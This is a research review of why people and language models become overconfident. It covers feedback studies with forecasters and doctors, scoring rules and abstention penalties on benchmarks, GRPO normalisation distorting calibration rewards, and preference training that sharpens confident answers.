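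*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points among the 12 people who took the long course. They were answering unrelated general-knowledge questions, so the result is a problem for the simple version of Keren's idea. A plausible explanation is that they saw a graph of 200 answers. A wrong answer to one question gives little guidance on the next, but the graph turns all 200 into examples of the same thing, the person's own use of numbers such as 90%.

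The summary can also help with forecasting, where people state their confidence before the answers are known. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people forecast 55 football games in each of four sessions. Feedback on their calibration improved it. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, people gave ranges that should contain the next value of a series with a stated probability. Their ranges were too narrow for that probability, but improved significantly after feedback.

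Professional forecasters seem to benefit too. In *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (1984), Allan Murphy and Harald Daan compared the first two years of an experiment with weather forecasters at Zierikzee in the Netherlands, and found that feedback on calibration was effective. The result is valuable because it comes from people at work rather than students answering a quiz. The forecasters could presumably see what the weather did in the first year too, so seeing outcomes had not been enough for them to forecast as well as they could. But comparing two successive years cannot fully separate the effect of feedback from that of another year's practice.

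### What people learn from it

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people who improved after a single session had mostly learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. Someone whose confidence is about 10 points too high can say 80% instead of 90% without getting any better at telling which answers are wrong.

Stone and Opel tested this idea with 84 students who knew little about art history. The students saw slides of artworks and judged the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then got a graph of their calibration and a few minutes of personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another group got a 30-minute lecture on the art of each period, and a third got neither. Everyone then judged 100 new slides, half hard and half easy.

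| Training | Right, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides | Right, easy slides | Overconfidence, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph and advice | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points |

The calibration advice lowered students' confidence by a similar amount on all the slides. This improved their calibration on the hard slides but left them slightly underconfident on the easy ones, and they were no better at telling earlier works from later ones. The lecture made students much more accurate and improved their discrimination, but teaching people a subject does not seem to improve their calibration. The students' confidence rose at least as fast as their accuracy, so they were no better calibrated on the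 hard slides and noticeably more overconfident on the easy ones.

Niu and Harvey found a similar uniform shift in their inflation experiments. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount whether a country's inflation was easy or hard to forecast. People had learned something about how often they were right on average, but not which forecasts to distrust.

The same was true even of people who study confidence for a living. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a research project for the US Navy, describes a test of 500 general-knowledge questions given to eight academic experts on confidence, 15 people the researchers had trained a year earlier, and 12 untrained people. The trained group had kept some of their advantage. The experts were slightly underconfident on average, but their confidence was no more sensitive to what they knew than the untrained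 group's. The researchers called the experts' lack of overconfidence a technical correction, which the experts could have made just from reading the literature.

Overconfidence can also be reduced without feedback. Koriat and colleagues asked 73 people to write down reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, partly because people got more answers right, though they received no feedback. In a follow-up, writing one reason for the chosen answer had almost no effect, while writing one reason against it improved calibration a little. Some overconfidence must therefore come from how people weigh evidence, and better feedback might never correct that part. Perceptronics also reports that simply warning people about overconfidence does not work.

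### Outcomes that people don't see

Many professionals get selective feedback, meaning that they learn the outcomes of only some of their cases, and their own decisions determine which ones. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. Several groups on Shanteau's list of poor performers have the same problem, including personnel selectors and college admissions officers, who rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done.

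In 1981 Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, who also studied how the doctors in the pneumonia study estimated probabilities, pointed out that those doctors learned the outcome mainly for patients they chose to X-ray. Suppose 1,000 patients come in with a cough. A doctor sends the 100 who look most ill for an X-ray, and 30 of them have pneumonia. Another 18 of the remaining 900 also have it, but they go home undiagnosed. The doctor has seen pneumonia in 30% of the cases with a known outcome, while the rate among all 1,000 patients is 4.8%. A doctor who judged the next coughing patient by the known cases would greatly overestimate the risk.

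It is less clear that this explains the overestimates the researchers found. The doctors appeared to use the base rate correctly, which they could hardly have done if they had taken it from their X-ray cases. Doctors also get complete feedback on the patients they do X-ray. If a doctor gives those patients a 70% chance of pneumonia and only 30% have it, the X-rays will show the overestimate, provided someone keeps count. But doctors may well not keep count, in which case they would lack the performance feedback that worked best in the experiments.

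Sometimes the expert's decision also changes the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who believed he could spot patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease. He therefore got plenty of clear feedback that seemed to confirm a skill he did not have.

Learning on the job can be uneven across tasks. Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) collected probability estimates from 56 pediatricians at different stages of training, covering 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Pediatricians further along in training were better at predicting which X-rays would show pneumonia, and their probabilities were better calibrated. For throat cultures, neither measure improved consistently with training.

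X-rays and throat cultures both give a definite result, so the feedback view needs another difference to explain why doctors improved with X-rays but not with cultures. One may be delay, since a culture takes a day or more to grow and the child has usually gone home by then. Another is that a sore throat may offer few valid cues. That could explain why the pediatricians didn't get better at picking out the positive cultures, but not why they were poorly calibrated. About 33% of the cultures were positive, so a doctor who had learned this could have been calibrated by saying 33% for every child. The study also compared different doctors at different stages of training rather than following the same doctors over time, so it can't establish that training caused the improvement with X-rays.

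### Models that learn by imitation

During training, a base model makes billions of predictions and gets the correct next token immediately after each one, which is more feedback, and faster, than any weather forecaster receives. The good calibration of many base models therefore fits the feedback view well.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is different, because the answers the model is trained to imitate don't depend on what it has already learned. Suppose one example answers a question about an obscure composer's birthday with a flat statement of the date. If the model had already learned the date, the example teaches it to state learned facts plainly, which is harmless. If it hadn't, it can reduce its penalty by memorising the date, but also by learning to answer such questions with a definite date. That second lesson carries over to composers whose birthdays it has never seen.

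Experiments on unfamiliar facts support this concern. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training questions whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned those answers slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those answers expressed uncertainty, the model tended to express uncertainty on other unfamiliar questions too.

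So developers can use imitation to teach a model to admit ignorance, but they must first test the model to find out which facts it lacks. The person who writes the example answers cannot know this in advance, and the right examples for one model may be wrong for another. Testing the model and labelling the examples based on the results supplies the feedback that imitation alone does not provide.

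These studies mostly measured errors and expressions of ignorance, not calibration in the strict sense. Imitation can leave a model's answer probabilities largely undamaged, as it did for the Mistral model trained with SFT alone, even if it gives the model a bad example of when to sound sure.

### Models trained on real forecasts

The closest match to weather forecasting is to have a model forecast real events and train it on what happened. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The model received related news headlines and questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. It reasoned about each question and stated a probability, and its reward depended on how close that probability was to the outcome. After training, it was about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a much stronger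 general model at the time, and considerably better calibrated.

Human forecasters have to wait for events to happen, but developers can train the model on questions that have already been resolved, as long as the outcome isn't in the text the model learned from or in the news they show it. A short training run can then cover years of forecasting experience. The questions vary far more than the daily chance of rain, so the result also suggests that the items don't have to be closely related if there are enough of them and the feedback is good.

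But this success does not show that outcomes alone are enough. The model's reward was based on the Brier score, so each outcome came with a score for the probability the model had stated. Because Turtel and colleagues supplied the outcomes and the scoring rule together, separating the effects of the two takes experiments that vary only the reward.

### Feedback that never reaches the confidence

Training that rewards correct answers is the main difficulty for the feedback view. The model attempts huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems, many of them closely related, and a program grades every attempt immediately and unambiguously. If feedback on repeated problems were sufficient for calibration, models trained this way should be among the best calibrated, but they often remain overconfident.

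Defenders of the view can reply that this training scores the model's answers but never compares its stated confidence with the outcome. A person who says 90% and turns out to be wrong can notice the mismatch and say 80% next time, but the model doesn't get that feedback.

The reward can also distort the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Suppose that on a certain kind of problem, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its chances earns an average reward of

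0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A model that always gives the more likely answer earns an average reward of 0.60, so training pushes the model to give that answer every time. If it did, its confidence, measured by how often its repeated answers agree, would be 100%, while its accuracy would be 60%. The logarithmic penalty used on base models would instead favour assigning the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. In practice, training usually stops well before the model puts all the probability on one answer.

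Rewarding a model for correct answers is thus more like Stone and Opel's art history lecture than their calibration graph. It can make the model much better at the task, and high confidence does little harm where the model becomes nearly always right. But the reward gives the model no incentive to be less confident on problems it still often gets wrong.

The reply is convincing, but it adds a requirement to the feedback view. Besides frequent, prompt and clear outcomes, the learner needs a way to compare those outcomes with its own confidence. Weather forecasters can do this by checking how often it rained on the days when they said 70%. A model in reinforcement learning learns only from its reward, so it is hard to tell whether poor calibration comes from missing feedback or bad scoring.

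## The view that scoring rules and penalties set the level of confidence

If bad scoring causes miscalibration, a person's confidence should depend on how mistakes are penalized. A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer does best by guessing, and a doctor who dreads one kind of mistake may skew every estimate to avoid it. Penalties clearly affect how often language models answer. They explain less about the inflated confidence that models state, because the usual reward for correct answers doesn't depend on stated confidence.

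### Weather forecasts and unneeded umbrellas

Meteorologists had the Brier score 15 years before the US National Weather Service began publishing rain probabilities nationwide. Forecasters also had daily feedback and years of practice, so the historical record can't show how much of their good calibration was due to the score.

Commercial forecasters have to please customers, who mind an unneeded umbrella less than a soaking, so they may have the same reason to overstate the chance of rain as the early forecasters in Salt Lake City. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website, daily over 14 months, and compared them with the rain recorded at 42 places across the United States. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

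A forecaster paid by the Brier score, where lower is better, would have had good reason to fix this error. If it rains 5.5% of the time, a forecast of 5.5% has an expected score of 0.052, while a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.073. The error was also common, since more than a quarter of all same-day forecasts were for 20%.

But the pattern doesn't look much like deliberate caution. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, although a company worried about complaints might be expected to inflate those too. Bickel and Kim suspect the editing software caused the pattern. Forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest changes to the probabilities that would fit the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated low probabilities as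 nearly equivalent.

People rarely edited the forecasts for seven to nine days ahead, and these had a different fault. The computer gave a 60% chance of rain in almost a quarter of its eight-day forecasts. Those eight-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.188, worse than the 0.167 they would have got by stating the average frequency of rain every time. Both faults look like side effects of the procedure, though a company might have found them sooner if overstating rain had lost it money.

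### Doctors who fear missing a case

Suppose a doctor considers missing a case of pneumonia nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary X-ray. An X-ray is worthwhile whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 10%, where the expected harms of the two errors are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). The doctor can order one without pretending that the chance is 50%. The difference in harm should affect the decision but not the probability estimate, though doctors may not keep the two separate.

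Heckerling, Tape and Wigton (1992), in *Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities for Ordering X-rays*, studied 52 physicians and 886 emergency patients with fever or respiratory complaints. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of pneumonia before seeing the X-ray. They also rated two mistakes, missing a pneumonia and ordering an unnecessary X-ray, on a scale from −50 ("worst thing I could do") to +50. Physicians who rated a miss as much worse than an unnecessary X-ray tended to give lower probabilities (a correlation of −0.30), the opposite of what we would expect if fear of a miss inflated estimates. Neither rating alone correlated significantly with the estimates.

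The choice of patients may explain this, because everyone in the study had an X-ray. Two doctors could agree about every patient, but one might X-ray anyone with more than a 10% chance of pneumonia and the other only those above 30%. If equal numbers of patients have chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, the first doctor's estimates for X-rayed patients average 40% and the second's average 50%. The first doctor, who is more fearful, appears to give lower estimates only because the patients with a 20% chance were X-rayed too.

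So the unequal consequences of different errors may have affected which patients these physicians X-rayed but not what they believed. The study provides no evidence that fear of a miss caused the overestimates that Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found, but it can't rule this out, since doctors who all fear a miss might inflate their estimates by a similar amount.

### Exams and the price of a wrong answer

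OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares language models to students taking a multiple-choice test, where a guess might be right but a blank always scores zero. Some standardized tests have long discouraged guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks, and they tell students the scoring rules in advance. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point means a blind guess gains nothing on average, because 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. A student who can rule out one option still gains 1/16 of a point on average by guessing.

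Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, even a random guess at someone's birthday is worth making, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Now suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and declining still scores 0. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, answering beats declining when

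*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving credit for declining to answer. If declining earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 points.

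Most prominent tests of language models give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from popular leaderboards and found only one that gave any. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users, and even under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing factual errors.

A small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Although o4-mini has higher accuracy, GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

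But a single penalty rewards honesty only near its own threshold. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure should do exactly the same as one that is 99% sure, so the score can't distinguish between them. A test that used many thresholds could. Suppose a model has confidence *c* and answers whenever the credit for declining is lower than *c*. Let *x* be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all credits from 0 to 1, its score is

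*cx* + (1 − *c*²)/2 = ½[1 + *x* − (*c* − *x*)²].

The last term is the Brier penalty, so repeating a test of when to answer over every possible threshold produces a proper scoring rule for confidence, with some extra credit for being right.

### Telling models the rules

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models adjust when they know how the scoring works. They gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in February 2026. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In the others, the prompt also stated the scoring rule, expressed as credit for declining. These were the average scores:

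| Model | Rule not stated, *L* = 0 | Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule helped every model when each error lost a point, and the models generally declined more questions as the credit for declining rose, but they still declined far too few. With stated rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. These negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9.

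Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, and it probably is in large part. But the scores show only that the models were over-assertive, and finding out whether they were overconfident would also require a measure of their confidence. The models could also have failed to apply the rule. A model might estimate fairly accurately that its answer is 60% likely to be right and still answer when the rule requires 75%. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, often declining to answer when they had stated high confidence.

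GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer questions it would have got wrong. When told in the prompt that only correct answers earned credit, it stopped declining almost entirely. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of the questions, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given without the instruction. The model therefore had some ability to identify questions it would get wrong, and the stated rule determined whether it used that ability.

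In the same study, Kalai and colleagues describe how scoring could affect models indirectly, through developers' choices. They had each model write two answers, check whether they agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. This reduced errors, but it also reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it. On that measure, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, even though the model wasn't told the scoring rule.

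With the rule stated, the method improved scores even when errors carried no penalty. In that case, however, the researchers had replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of declining to answer. More importantly, the experiment didn't involve training a model. It shows that the choice of score can determine whether a developer would want a more cautious model, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence came from such choices.

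### How rewards for correctness sharpen probabilities

In training that rewards correct answers, the score changes the model directly and pushes it to always give the most likely answer. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, the model scores best on average by giving the first every time.

If the model gives the first answer with probability *x*, its average reward is

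0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.3 + 0.4*x*.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with 30%, and a model earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Its expected score rises in a straight line from 0.58, when it gives each answer in proportion to its chances, to 0.70, when it always gives the likelier one. Training on this score therefore pushes the model toward a single answer, which researchers call sharpening. A penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome pushes forecasters to extremes for the same reason, because the expected penalty also changes in a straight line as the forecast moves.

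The pressure also weakens as the model approaches certainty. When a model turns internal scores into probabilities in the standard way, the effect of a small training step is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the probability of the first of the two answers. This product is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely, 0.09 when *x* is 90% and about 0.01 when *x* is 99%. The weakening helps explain why training can make probabilities much too extreme without making the model completely certain.

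Sharpening accounts for inflated answer probabilities and for too much agreement among repeated answers. It doesn't explain inflated statements of confidence, because the reward doesn't depend on them. If the model states its confidence as a number after the answer, rewarding a right answer makes the model more likely to state whichever number followed it, high or low, and for any given answer these effects cancel out on average. Correctness rewards therefore neither cause the model to exaggerate its confidence nor correct it if it already does. The exaggeration must have a further cause, perhaps the example answers the model imitated or the preferences of the people who compared its answers.

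### An algorithm that undoes honest scoring

The obvious remedy is to include the stated confidence in the reward, using a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this can fail if the training algorithm distorts the reward. The paper examines group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models that reason before they answer. For each question, the model writes several responses, and GRPO strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. The distortion comes from a step called normalisation, in which GRPO divides each response's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary.

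Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. The arithmetic is simplest with the Brier score:

| Outcome | Penalty for saying 70% | Penalty for saying 90% | Better answer | Lead before division | Lead after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.08 | 2 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 70% | 0.32 | 2 |

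Before the division, saying 70% scores better on average than saying 90%. It scores slightly worse when the event happens, which is most of the time, but much better when it doesn't, so its average lead is (0.3 × 0.32) − (0.7 × 0.08) = 0.04. The division makes every lead the same size. Saying 90% then has an average lead of (0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 2) = 0.8, only because it scores better more often. The division has removed the large penalty for a confident mistake, which is what makes the Brier score proper.

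Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. The model could output any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Trained with GRPO, it learned to output 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below. Trained with GRPO without the division, or with either of two other common algorithms, it learned to output probabilities close to the true ones.

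They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real biology experiments. The model had to state the probability that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in the cell. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. On genes held back from training, its expected calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the problem. Early in the GRPO run, the reward on separate test cases began to fall, although training was supposed to raise it.

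This is good evidence that scoring can cause overconfidence, because the compared runs had the same data and the same reward. But it doesn't explain most of the overconfidence in existing models, because ordinary correctness rewards include no incentive for honest confidence, so the division has none to undo. The result matters most to developers who try to reward calibrated confidence, since they need to check both the reward and what the algorithm does with it.

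### Released models and public tests

Developers who compete on the same public tests produce models that differ in their willingness to answer. If the tests set that willingness, the models should behave alike. The clearest evidence of the difference comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test by the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, but not by how much.

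The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers. In late 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which means that when it didn't answer correctly, it almost always gave a partial answer or said it didn't know. In September, before removing some easy questions from the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

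Differences in knowledge don't explain such gaps in hallucination rates. At the test's launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, yet its hallucination rate was 26%. Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, only three gave more right answers than wrong ones.

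But a high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is overconfident. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and if a wrong answer loses one point, it should answer every question. Yet its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered the other 20 wrong instead of abstaining. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score on the test (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 67, with 79% of its answers correct. About 12% were therefore wrong, so its hallucination rate was more than half, even though nearly nine in ten of its clearly right or wrong answers were right.

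The rate therefore measures assertiveness, and the objection still has force when applied to assertiveness. Developers face the same leaderboards but make very different choices about when a model should answer, so public scores can't be the only influence on those choices.

Each developer could still be responding to its own scoring, since a company decides which rewards to use in training and how much weight to give each test. Rates have changed quickly within single companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Argon later reached 4%, though the comparison between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 is approximate because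 the set of questions changed in between. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy.

Such large changes suggest that developers can adjust how readily a model guesses, but outsiders can't tell whether a new penalty, different example answers or something else caused them. Knowing about the incentive evidently wasn't enough to remove it. In September 2025 OpenAI argued for penalising confident errors, yet its later model GPT-5.6 Sol guessed more than GPT-5 had.

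Public scoring has started to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives 10% of the firm's overall index to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. This rewards models for declining to answer, but the formula can also lower a model's score when it learns a fact. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 questions declined earns 10.04 points out of 15. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, and its total falls to 10.00. The simple penalty for errors proposed by Kalai and colleagues doesn't have this flaw, although too high a penalty could make models decline questions they would probably get right.

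## The view that audiences reward confident answers

Rewards for correct answers don't depend on a model's stated confidence, so they can't explain why models state such high confidence. Preference training might explain it if raters like answers that sound sure. People often take an adviser's confidence as a sign of competence, and reward models give high scores to answers that state high confidence. But preference training can also make a model's probabilities too extreme even when raters don't prefer confident answers.

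### Confidence as a sign of competence

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to an early press release on the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were correct on about the same number, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

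The students believed that the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, that this adviser had been right more often. Price and Stone call this inference the confidence heuristic. It is a sensible shortcut when more confident advisers tend to be more accurate, but an adviser can exploit it by exaggerating their confidence.

Competition seems to encourage exaggeration. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), advisers tried to sell their advice to customers. The advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with one customer, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competing with other advisers made them more overconfident.

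Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes a game of this kind from Moore's research, in which people guessed weights over eight rounds and could buy advice from one of four advisers. Buyers saw how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's answer. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence influenced their choices more. This increase in precision disappeared when buyers had only one adviser, whose advice they could accept or refuse. Raters in preference training usually choose between competing answers, so their task is closer to the version with four advisers.

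Confident advisers can lose credibility if people find out they were wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people estimate strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time, and they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. In a second study, feedback was unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident.

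If raters behave the same way, preference training should harm calibration most on questions they can't easily check. A rater who knows the capital of Australia will mark down a confident wrong answer about it, but may well reward one about contract law.

*Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) reports four experiments and a survey of advice professionals. Human advisers expressed more overconfidence than people making private judgments, even after the recipients of their advice had punished them for it. They raised their stated confidence above their private beliefs when others would judge their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent. Penalties may work better on AI models, because training adjusts a model directly to the reward it receives.

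### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

People who dislike an unsure adviser may still accept uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events such as sports games. In examples given in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants rated advisers lower if they began with "I am not sure, but I think" than if they simply predicted that the Chicago Cubs would win. But giving the Cubs a 57% chance did not lower ratings, and neither did giving a range for the total score. The one exception was "probably", which participants disliked from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident.

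When participants had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) followed this up with 12 studies in which a total of 17,615 participants had money at stake. In all but one, participants were more likely to choose advice that came with a confidence interval (a range meant to contain the true value), although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

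These results conflict less with Price and Stone's than they seem to. Price and Stone's students chose between two sets of probabilities and preferred the more extreme ones. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction about a game whose outcome nobody can be sure of. Someone could consistently prefer a 57% forecast to a flat prediction and an 80% forecast to a 57% one. So advisers may still lose clients by giving honest probabilities, even if giving probabilities does not in itself put clients off.

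Audiences also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think more reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. An adviser who makes several predictions can seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, if their confidence also varies more between predictions. Such an audience could reward discrimination, provided the adviser's confidence is higher for the more accurate predictions.

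### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

Preference training can turn a mild taste among raters into something the assistant does almost every time. Suppose raters see two versions of the same answer, one flat and one hedged, and choose the flat one 60% of the time. A standard reward model gives each answer a score *R*, fitted so that

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)).

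The flat version's score must exceed the other version's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to match the raters' preferences. Developers then train the assistant to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model used both versions equally often and the penalty has strength β, the best policy uses the flat version with odds of e^(0.41/β) to 1.

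| Strength of the penalty (β) | Flat version used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Published experiments often set β at 0.1 or lower, although training usually stops before the assistant reaches the best policy. If raters had preferred the hedged version by the same margin, the same training would have produced hedging 98% of the time. If they had been indifferent, the training would not have favored either version.

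The arithmetic is the same when the two answers differ in content. Suppose raters are unsure which of two dates is right for a battle, and 60% choose the first. At β = 0.1, the assistant gives that date 98% of the time. Its answer probability is now far too high, and its repeated answers agree far too often, even though nobody rewarded it for sounding confident.

The best-known early sign that post-training damages calibration came from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed that the finished assistant was less well calibrated than the base model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit the report with first observing the problem in models trained on preferences. But comparing the model before and after post-training can't show whether the raters' taste or the strength of the optimisation caused the decline.

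### What reward models do with stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models directly, using about 3,000 pairs of answers from a standard test called RewardBench. One answer in each pair is known to be better. The researchers added a random confidence rating to each answer, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10), and checked which answer scored higher. They did this both with and without a prompt that asked for a confidence rating and explained the scale. These are the results for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, one of 15 reward models they tested:

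| Comparison | Outcome counted | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer and worse answer, no ratings | Worse answer wins | 8% | 8% |
| Better answer with low rating, worse answer with high rating | Worse answer wins | 59% | 11% |
| Same better answer with high and low ratings | High rating wins | 97% | 61% |
| Same worse answer with high and low ratings | High rating wins | 87% | 53% |

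The result in the third row is reasonable, because a better answer deserves more confidence. But the last row shows a bias, since a high rating shouldn't help a worse answer. With the prompt, all 15 reward models favoured high ratings on worse answers. Without it, the bias was usually weaker, and two models slightly or clearly favoured low ratings.

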